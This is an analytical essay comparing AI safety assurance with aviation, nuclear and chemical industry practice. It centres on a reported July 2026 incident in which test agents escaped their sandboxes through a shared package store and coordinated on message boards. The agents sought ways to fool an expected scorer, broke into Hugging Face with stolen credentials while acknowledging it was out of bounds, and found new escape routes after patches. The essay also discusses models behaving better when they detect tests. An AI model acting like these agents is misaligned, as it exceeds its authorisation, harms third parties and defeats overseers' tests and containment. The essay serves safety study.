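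In his view, regulators could never fully enforce these habits. They can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification of an old one, but no rule can define exactly what counts as light. Someone also has to judge which parts are critical to safety. Much of the safety that people credit to calculation and inspection therefore depended on the good judgement of manufacturers, particularly Boeing.

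Reactors have no comparable record. Even if none had melted down in the 15,247 reactor-years that Raju counted, the 3/T rule would have put the rate only below about one in 5,000 reactor-years, which is too loose a bound to confirm the American target of one in 10,000. Reactor designs also vary considerably, so a lesson from one may not apply to another. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) therefore calls reactor safety assessments fundamentally implausible.

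*Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, a study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, finds that the nuclear industry learned invaluable lessons from some less severe incidents and operating anomalies, as well as from its disasters. This is evidence that reactors can become safer through experience. But operators can learn a lot from small incidents without anyone being able to show that their plant meets a target of one in 10,000.

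Aviation has also changed its designs more boldly than Downer's account suggests. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, depended on computers to fly. *Design for Validation*, a paper on how to make such systems easier to check, calls this step premature. An official at the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the aircraft, admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software. The A320 became one of the world's most common airliners. A large change can therefore turn out well, but the people who approved this one did not know that it would until they had seen years of flights, as Downer would expect.

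It is harder to tell how much of aviation's safety came from stable designs rather than from better pilots, weather forecasts and air traffic control, since all of them improved over the same decades. His explanation is also based on a single industry. Still, the main point doesn't depend on that explanation, because nobody has another way to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### A million copies of a model

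AI seems to offer a shortcut. A million copies of a model running round the clock would log three billion hours in 125 days. If no copy caused a catastrophe, the developer could apparently claim to have met aviation's target.

However, a million copies also create far more risk. At one catastrophe in a billion hours, they would together cause one every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. Suppose people instead wanted the million copies together to be as safe as one system across that fleet of 1,000 aircraft, with a one in ten chance of a catastrophe in 30 years. By the 3/T rule, the developer would need 900 years without a catastrophe to show this. Adding copies would not shorten that time, because it increases the experience and the risk in the same proportion.

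The copies also share every fault, so one unusual condition could make them all fail together. If that condition arises once in ten years, a 125-day trial has only about a 3 per cent chance of including it, however many copies take part. Airliners of the same type share faults too. In late 2025, European and American regulators required airlines to change the software on A320-family aircraft because of a problem linked to solar radiation. Airlines acted quickly. *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* (Learmount, 2025) reports that, according to Airbus, only about 100 aircraft still needed the change by 1 December. An AI company can update the copies on its own servers even faster. But if it retrains the model to fix a fault, it may also change unrelated behaviour, and much of the earlier record may no longer apply.

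Models rarely stay the same long enough to build up a record. Even between releases, companies change the instructions, tools and software around them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. To carry evidence over from an old model to a new one, a developer would have to know how similar the two are in the ways that matter for safety. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

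The failure-free hours of testing also have to resemble later use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers cannot use tests in one environment to predict how it will do in another. Customers constantly find new uses for AI models. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the rare input that does harm, and they can find in an afternoon what ordinary users would not come across in a billion hours.

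Someone must also decide whether an hour passed without a failure. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method of telling right results from wrong ones could be trusted. A plane crash is obvious, but an AI agent that leaves a security flaw in a bank's software may seem to have done its work well until a thief finds the flaw.

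The most troubling problem is that some models recognise tests. Developers and outside testers have reported that frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. In some experiments, models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Nobody knows how often models notice a test without writing it down, or how much noticing changes their behaviour.

More testing does not expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a model would produce the same clean record as a safe one, so the record cannot be used to tell them apart, even after three billion hours. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut the pollution, and regulators discovered this from measurements on the road. Developers can make tests more realistic. They can also study what models do in real work, but by then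 a dangerous model is already in a position to do harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's own methods failed badly when two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. In total, 346 people died. Barkett and colleagues trace the crashes to a decision about how much to change an old aircraft.

Airbus had announced a new version of the A320, and Boeing wanted to compete quickly. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new airliner. If the FAA certified the result as a variant of the existing 737, airlines could also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. But the 737's airframe was not designed for the larger engines Boeing put on it, and the engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate by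 pushing the nose down.

MCAS began as a minor system that would act only in rare cases, when the nose was pitched steeply upwards. During development, Boeing widened its authority and let it rely on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two. On both flights, the sensor data was wrong, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not overcome it in time. At each stage, somebody had assessed the change and found it acceptable.

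The FAA did not catch this, partly because Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis and certification on its behalf. According to Barkett and colleagues, congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification.

Regulators may not be able to do all the work themselves. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, describes certification as "regulating the social in lieu of the technical". The FAA cannot match a manufacturer's knowledge of its own aircraft, so it has to judge which of the manufacturer's people to trust. AI regulators would depend on companies even more because, as Barkett and colleagues note, people learn how to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception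 by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Downer blames the MAX crashes on avoidable shortcomings in the design, so they were not rational accidents in his sense. Engineers had long known that a critical system should not depend on one sensor. But the crashes do illustrate his point about light modifications. Boeing's five decades of experience with the 737 were good evidence about the parts it had kept, but almost none about MCAS. Boeing and the FAA treated the MAX as a variant, and so applied the old aircraft's record to a system that had never flown in it.

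In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts, but nobody died. Downer found the mistake ominous because it was so ordinary. He thinks that Boeing built its record on costly decisions whose benefits took decades to appear, and that a company that stops making such decisions will not see the consequences for years. If he is right, today's accident rate partly reflects how well people did their jobs a generation ago.

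The two crashes show that even a mature regulatory system depends on somebody recognising when a design is new enough to need fresh evidence. An AI company has to make that judgement with every release, under the same pressure from competitors and without five decades of experience. The crashes do not show that strict regulation of aircraft is useless. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

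### How aviation learns

Aviation relies on independent investigators to find out why aircraft crash. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) dates the first independent investigation to 1912 and Britain's permanent investigation body to 1915. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. It can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer in its reports.

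The lessons were often simple. In one example from Higgins, pilots forgot to lower the landing gear, so the industry installed warning systems. These improvements came only after crashes, so the industry gradually looked for ways to find problems earlier. One is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people report mistakes and hazards in confidence and without punishment. A pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows why, and is unlikely to tell anyone if it means losing a licence. The sociologist Braithwaite observes that aviation regulators tend to reward people who admit errors and punish those who hide them.

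In 1997, American airlines, unions and government agencies set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for trends in these reports and in data from ordinary flights. Investigators had mostly used flight recorders to explain crashes. Recordings from flights that landed safely can now show analysts, for instance, that aircraft are approaching a certain runway too fast, so they can act before one overshoots it. The team decided early on that airlines would share their data and not compete on safety.

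### Investigating AI accidents

Macrae, who studies organisations at Nottingham University, wants AI to have investigators of this kind. He contrasts air crash investigators with the police in the film *Blade Runner*, who hunt down rogue androids and destroy them in secret. He thinks people too often respond to AI failures like those police, by looking for a faulty machine or a guilty operator. An investigator would instead study the whole system, including the company and its regulator, and ask why the decisions that led to the accident made sense to people at the time. The purpose would be to learn rather than to decide who was liable. Everyone involved could contribute, but the investigators would have the final say over their findings.

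Macrae treated the escaped machine as science fiction, a comparison that has held up poorly since the summer of 2026. Somebody has to stop a rogue agent quickly, without waiting for a report. But his advice applies just as well once the agent has been stopped, because a company that only shuts it down learns nothing about why the sandbox failed or who had dismissed the warnings.

His own examples also show that investigators can recommend changes but need a regulator, a court or public pressure to make a company adopt them. The NTSB has already examined crashes of partly automated cars. Tesla did not even acknowledge the recommendations that followed a fatal crash in 2016. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company promised a safety management system for its test vehicles within five years.

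By 2026, AI had some compulsory incident reporting but nothing like aviation's system. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws concentrate on serious events, whereas aviation learns much from small mistakes that hurt nobody. Researchers also run public databases of AI failures, drawn mostly from news reports. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which can demand evidence from a company and publish what it finds. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote its own report on the attack.

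Barkett and colleagues want AI versions of the NTSB and the confidential reporting system. Higgins suggests an AI counterpart of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and a button that would let users report a bad result to both that group and the company. Airlines agreed to share safety data partly because a crash on one airline frightens customers away from all of them, and AI companies may have a similar reason to share. But a detailed account of how an agent broke out could help an attacker, or show competitors how the company trains its models. Some reports would have to stay confidential, at least until other companies had fixed the same weakness.

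AI investigators would have one advantage over air crash investigators, who cannot repeat the flight that crashed. A company can record everything an agent does and run the same model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time.

Aviation had many accidents to learn from, and the world could survive all of them. By Higgins's count, about 185,000 people have died in more than 89,000 civilian accidents since 1903, an average of about two per accident. Even after the worst crashes, investigators and manufacturers were still there to improve thousands of other aircraft. An AI catastrophe on the scale that Amodei and others fear might leave nobody able to apply the lesson, so AI companies would have to learn from much smaller failures. That works if small failures have the same causes as large ones, as they often do in aircraft. But a model that behaved well until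 it could do serious damage would provide very few small failures to study.

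## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: was it a normal accident?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the attack came from its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test. The attack did limited damage but left an unusually full record, including about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. That record makes the attack a good case for asking whether Perrow's theory applies to AI.

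Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's systems and its response, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the agents. METR's three investigators, one of them from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They write about what the agents believed and wanted, but their evidence is the text the models produced while working on their tasks.

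### The test and the warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a separate sandbox without direct internet access.

The agents still had to install software, so their sandboxes could all reach an internal store of software packages. The store fetched packages from outside so that the agents would not have to. OpenAI had arranged it this way partly for security, but the agents used the store to leave each other messages and later to get out of their sandboxes. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it if they had it. By the next day, other agents were finding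 such notes and leaving their own.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes through the store, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Paused cyber tests, rebuilt the store and blocked the known flaw |
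| 7–8 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw and set up a new board | Restarted the tests |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

### The attack and its attribution

About 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with its safeguards on.

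On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own secret credentials. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in less than 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. Most of them stopped at the same moment, around 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

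OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered that its own agents were responsible for the attack after an alert on 19 July about a different set of agents, which were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and warned the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI told the public the next day.

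### The agents' motive

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw the agent has to use cannot reveal the flag. The developers did not intend this, and they estimate it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

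Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had concluded from the ExploitGym research paper that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Although OpenAI had not switched on any such check, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

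OpenAI gives a different motive, saying the agents were trying to find the solutions online, and Fortune (2026) also reported in July that they were looking for answers. METR's version fits the facts better, because the agents already had the flags and many of them had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Still, the two motives overlapped. Of 100 agents METR examined that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

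These counts are uncertain, because METR's investigators used AI agents to read the transcripts and did not have time to check this classification carefully. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that it might have deliberately misled the investigators. This is a possible common-cause failure, because the same flaw in the model could have contributed to the attack and distorted the analysis of it. METR had little choice, though, since three people could not have read the transcripts in six days.

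### Perrow's criteria

A normal accident needs several failures that interact. The Hugging Face incident combined impossible tasks, a persistent model, a shared store with unknown flaws, disabled safeguards, and credentials that strangers had left on the internet. OpenAI calls it "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The store also did more than one job, as the pressurizer did at Three Mile Island. OpenAI thought of it as a way to deliver packages, but it also connected sandboxes that were otherwise separate. Perrow would have noticed that the store was partly a safety measure, and that the accident happened during a safety test, as at Chernobyl.

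The interactions also have to be ones that nobody anticipated, and here the record is mixed. OpenAI's staff had known since May that agents were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, and AI researchers had known for a decade that models sometimes cheat on their tasks. But apparently nobody expected hundreds of agents with separate tasks to organise themselves. Some handed out assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn something. The staff who rebuilt the store in July treated it as software with a security flaw, and repaired the flaw without realising that the agents would look for another.

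The incident does not meet the criterion of tight coupling. The attack moved quickly, but the first clear warning came more than six weeks earlier, and three days passed between the restart of the tests and the first use of Hugging Face's credentials. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point in that time and lost only some results. An agent does nothing once its computer stops, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

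The incident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. It involved complex interactions, but people had foreseen important parts of it and had time to act. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues the opposite and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread much faster than he intended, and within hours it had disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The comparison supports the essay's advice to treat an accidental attack as preparation for deliberate ones. But the worm was much more tightly coupled than OpenAI's test, because its author had no way to call it back.

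The agents were tightly coupled to one another, as Bianchi and colleagues had predicted, which made the attack faster and more capable. But the coupling that matters for prevention also depends on whether the people in charge can stop the system, and OpenAI was able to stop this one.

### Faulty isolation or a faulty organisation?

Several security specialists quoted in Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) blamed human error for the escape. The researcher Martin Boone said that an isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet, and Jake Williams called the incident a huge failure of control on OpenAI's part. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop ExploitGym, pointed out that it comes with its own sandbox and tight limits on network access, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews. Companies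 can substitute their own sandbox, as OpenAI did.

This explanation is right about prevention, since the agents could not have reached Hugging Face from computers that had no route to the internet. OpenAI apparently agrees, because after the incident it cut the store off from its research sandboxes completely. But "a known fault in one component" is not quite accurate, because OpenAI had repaired the known fault on 6 July. Just after midnight on the 8th, within a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again through a flaw that nobody had known about.

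The case against the organisation is stronger than the case against any one component. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet the company admits that when it rebuilt the store a week later, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know the board existed or why it mattered. This is very close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

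OpenAI also helped to create the behaviour. It reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating or by tampering with their surroundings, and that both became more common as training went on. It had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to unofficial channels. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling such agents "rogue", because investigators who concentrate on the model may overlook the managers who designed its environment. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident.

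There is less evidence that commercial pressure caused these mistakes. OpenAI restarted the tests about two days after finding that its agents had taken over the store, which looks hasty, but neither report explains the decision. Vaughan traced the pressure on NASA through years of memos and interviews, but nobody outside OpenAI has comparable records for July. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that passing earlier tests gives companies false assurance. The decision of 27 June seems a better example of normalisation, since the staff had found agents not following the test's rules and let them continue.

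### A hazard that searches

Poor isolation and poor management would explain a chemical leak equally well, but they do not account for the second escape. After OpenAI blocked one route through the store, its agents kept trying until they found another, whereas water does not look for another way out after engineers repair a faulty valve.

This changes the arithmetic of defence in depth. Suppose a system has two barriers, and each stops all but one in 10,000 attempts. A random fault that has to defeat both at once gets through once in 100 million times. Even after 10,000 such faults, the chance that any has got through is about 1 in 10,000.

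Now suppose that agents make 10,000 attempts on the first barrier, share any way through that they find, and then make 10,000 attempts on the second. Their chance of getting past each barrier is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and their chance of getting past both is about 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 per cent. The barriers are just as independent as before. The agents do far better because they keep what they gain at the first barrier while they work on the second. Real attempts are not random draws like these, and an agent that learns from its failures may do better still.

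In the attack, agents got out through the store, took over someone else's poorly protected computer, and used it as a base. From there they used exposed credentials and newly discovered flaws to reach Hugging Face. They posted each success on the board, so an agent that arrived late could start from where the others had got to.

OpenAI concludes from this that companies need several independent controls, because a group of agents would then have to get round all of them "simultaneously". But the agents in this incident got round the barriers one at a time. Extra layers help most if somebody notices the first breach and closes it before the agents get through the next barrier, so that they have to start again.

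Even a rebuild may not be enough. The rebuild on 6 July erased the old message board, but it did not remove the habits that the research model had acquired from using it. OpenAI reports that the model had been learning during the weeks when the board and the route to the internet were open.

Safety engineers can estimate how often a part fails in normal use by counting failures, whereas security engineers look for an attacker's easiest way in. A lock might withstand a million turns of the wrong key and still be useless if a burglar can pick it in ten seconds. Its average performance is a poor guide because the burglar does not choose a method at random. Security engineers therefore pay people to attack their systems, assume that any one barrier may fall, and limit what an intruder gains by getting past it. They also have to repeat this work when attackers improve. Unlike a valve that wears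 out, a sandbox can become unsafe without changing, because the company puts a more capable model in it.

The same distinction applies to methods of calculating risk. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulates an escape as a chain of five stages, each with a fixed probability, much as a reactor analyst would. For the stages where the agent has a choice, it recommends replacing the fixed probabilities with a model of what the agent or its operator is trying to achieve. Such a model would be more realistic but harder to check, because there is no standard data on an agent's preferences.

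Unlike a bank guarding against burglars, an AI developer can change the attacker. OpenAI can stop rewarding models for cheating and train them to stop when a task is impossible. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. If the training works, fewer models will try hard to get past the barriers. But no company can yet show that such training has worked, so companies still need barriers that would hold if it had not.

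### Were the agents really pursuing a goal?

All this may make the agents sound more purposeful than they were. OpenAI had told them to attack software, removed the safeguards, and given many of them tasks they could not do. The agents then did roughly what they had learned to do in training. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

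The agents were also confused much of the time. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and some thought Hugging Face might be running parts of the test, which it was not. METR found that many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something interesting. As far as METR could tell, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test. This is the company's own measurement, but it counts against the idea that these models had a fixed desire to escape.

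However, the argument about barriers requires only that the system keeps trying different routes and builds on whatever works. The system does not need malice, a fixed desire or even a sensible plan. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses the incident with a branch of game theory that describes how large populations respond to incentives, and likewise holds that this does not require knowing what the agents are like.

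METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so ignorance does not explain the attack either. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Recognising the limit and joining in anyway would be strong evidence of intent in a person. It is weaker evidence in a model, because nobody knows how closely the text a model writes reflects the process behind its actions. Still, putting a rule in the instructions was not enough to keep these agents within bounds, even when they restated the rule correctly.

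Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, who mostly treat such incidents as a crisis of alignment. They seem right to look there, because better isolation would have prevented this attack, but the agents' persistence determined how good the isolation had to be.

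### The other test incidents

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had inadvertently attacked other organisations during safety tests, according to the article reposted by SoylentNews. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cyber tests. METR cites that report as evidence that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

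Kapoor and Narayanan describe more cases involving OpenAI's agents, including some agents that used an old wiki to communicate and others that attacked a public software repository. Some claims about agents are less well supported than others. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a news report of growing doubts that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's Medicare portal.

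Several incidents in one summer would be much weaker evidence that AI agents are hard to contain if one contractor had built the tests and made the same mistake in each, because they would be a single common-cause failure rather than independent failures. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was involved in one of the other incidents. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that the incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. A contractor's mistake cannot explain that attack, because OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure. To rule out a common cause among the other incidents, an investigator would need to know who set up each test and whether they reused the same network settings.

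The same cause can be present at several companies even if they don't use the same contractor. Any developer that uses ExploitGym also gets its impossible tasks, and most developers reward models for finishing what they start. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested part of this by running 70 agents on an offline network with a shared place to leave files. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model much weaker than the ones in OpenAI's test. Half of them lacked a key that they needed. The first request for a key appeared after 62 seconds, on a message board that the agents had improvised. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests and all 35 read others' posts.

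So the message board was not peculiar to OpenAI's research model. But asking a stranger for a key is much less serious than attacking a company, and the experiment could not reproduce the flaws that let OpenAI's agents out. It does suggest that anyone who gives many agents a shared place to write should expect them to use it to communicate.

### The Flash Crash

Automated trading produced an accident that fits Perrow's theory much better. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, on the day. The two American market regulators published their investigation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

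They found that an investment fund had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts whose value follows the share prices of large companies. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster still. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

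Each of these programs apparently did what its owner designed it to do, and the damage came from how they affected one another. Nobody could have worked out what was happening in the time available. However, prosecutors later charged a London trader with misleading the market that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but people still disagree about how much he contributed.

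An automatic safeguard on the futures exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The pause restored some slack to a tightly coupled system, which Perrow's critics say engineers can do. Regulators soon introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

OpenAI's pause in early July lasted about two days but achieved much less than the exchange's five-second halt. That halt worked because the low price gave other traders a reason to buy, and because no program was trying to get round the halt. OpenAI did not change enough during its pause, so its agents went back to the same impossible tasks with the same tendencies and soon found another flaw in the same store.

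The attack also left little time for human decisions. On 11 July, secret credentials appeared on the message board just 26 minutes after they were first taken from Hugging Face's servers. Under the procedure that OpenAI described in August, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and they must then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the first alert had come from the breach itself, hundreds of agents could have had the credentials before anybody decided whether to pause. An automatic pause, like the exchange's or the one that OpenAI proposed in September for training runs, would not have to wait for that decision.

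## Industry self-regulation after Three Mile Island and Bhopal

After the attack on Hugging Face, the largest AI companies promised to let outsiders check their safety work, although no federal law required it. Two older industries also responded to a disaster by regulating themselves. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care after Bhopal. Some people now want AI companies to copy INPO, which has a much better reputation than Responsible Care.

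### The nuclear institute

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After Three Mile Island, a utility that ran its reactors well could still lose them if another utility had a meltdown, because the public would turn against every utility with reactors. Each utility therefore had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. President Carter's commission on the accident had recommended a body like INPO, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

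INPO sends a team to each plant, usually for about two weeks roughly every two years. The team includes engineers borrowed from other utilities, who watch operators and maintenance crews and can recognise bad habits because they do the same job. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes a closed annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives every company's score, so those with poor scores had to sit among the people whose plants they were endangering.

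Between visits, INPO monitors data such as equipment performance and the number of unplanned events. A company can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it writes up an "area for improvement", an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

The utilities that INPO inspects also control it. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities. Outside pressure therefore matters a great deal. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs a utility money as well as embarrassing it. The insurer's property programme covers the whole American reactor fleet, and American Nuclear Insurers reinsures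 part of the programme.

The federal regulator, the NRC, can shut a plant down. In March 1987 it closed Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change. The following January, INPO's president sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the owner's two top executives soon left. This peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had closed the plant.

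It is harder to show that INPO made reactors safer. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, says in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) that INPO improved both safety and the industry's economic performance. Rees also judged INPO highly successful. But every American utility with a reactor joined, so researchers have no comparison group, and the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time.

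The accident record does not settle the question either. By Raju's count, Three Mile Island is the only meltdown at an American commercial reactor, and roughly nine tenths of the country's reactor-years have come since. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single meltdown would still have had about a one in ten chance of falling in the first tenth of those reactor-years. The record is therefore weak evidence that reactors became safer, and it cannot separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's.

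### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that most people, except those living near a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

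The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and the chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When the first large study of the programme came out, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

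That study was King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 chemical facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox compared these members with the rest of the industry.

King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity because some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate. This let them compare large, dirty branches of the industry fairly with small, clean ones.

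King and Lenox found that large companies, well-known companies and those with high emissions for their size and type were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for all fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed an effect. Their data therefore provide no evidence that membership helped, and only tentative evidence that it did harm.

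Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. But Lenox credited most of the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

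King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of penalties. A dirty company can join to look respectable, which economists call adverse selection. Once it has joined, it can adopt the codes on paper without following them, which is moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, since one company's failure often harms the whole industry.

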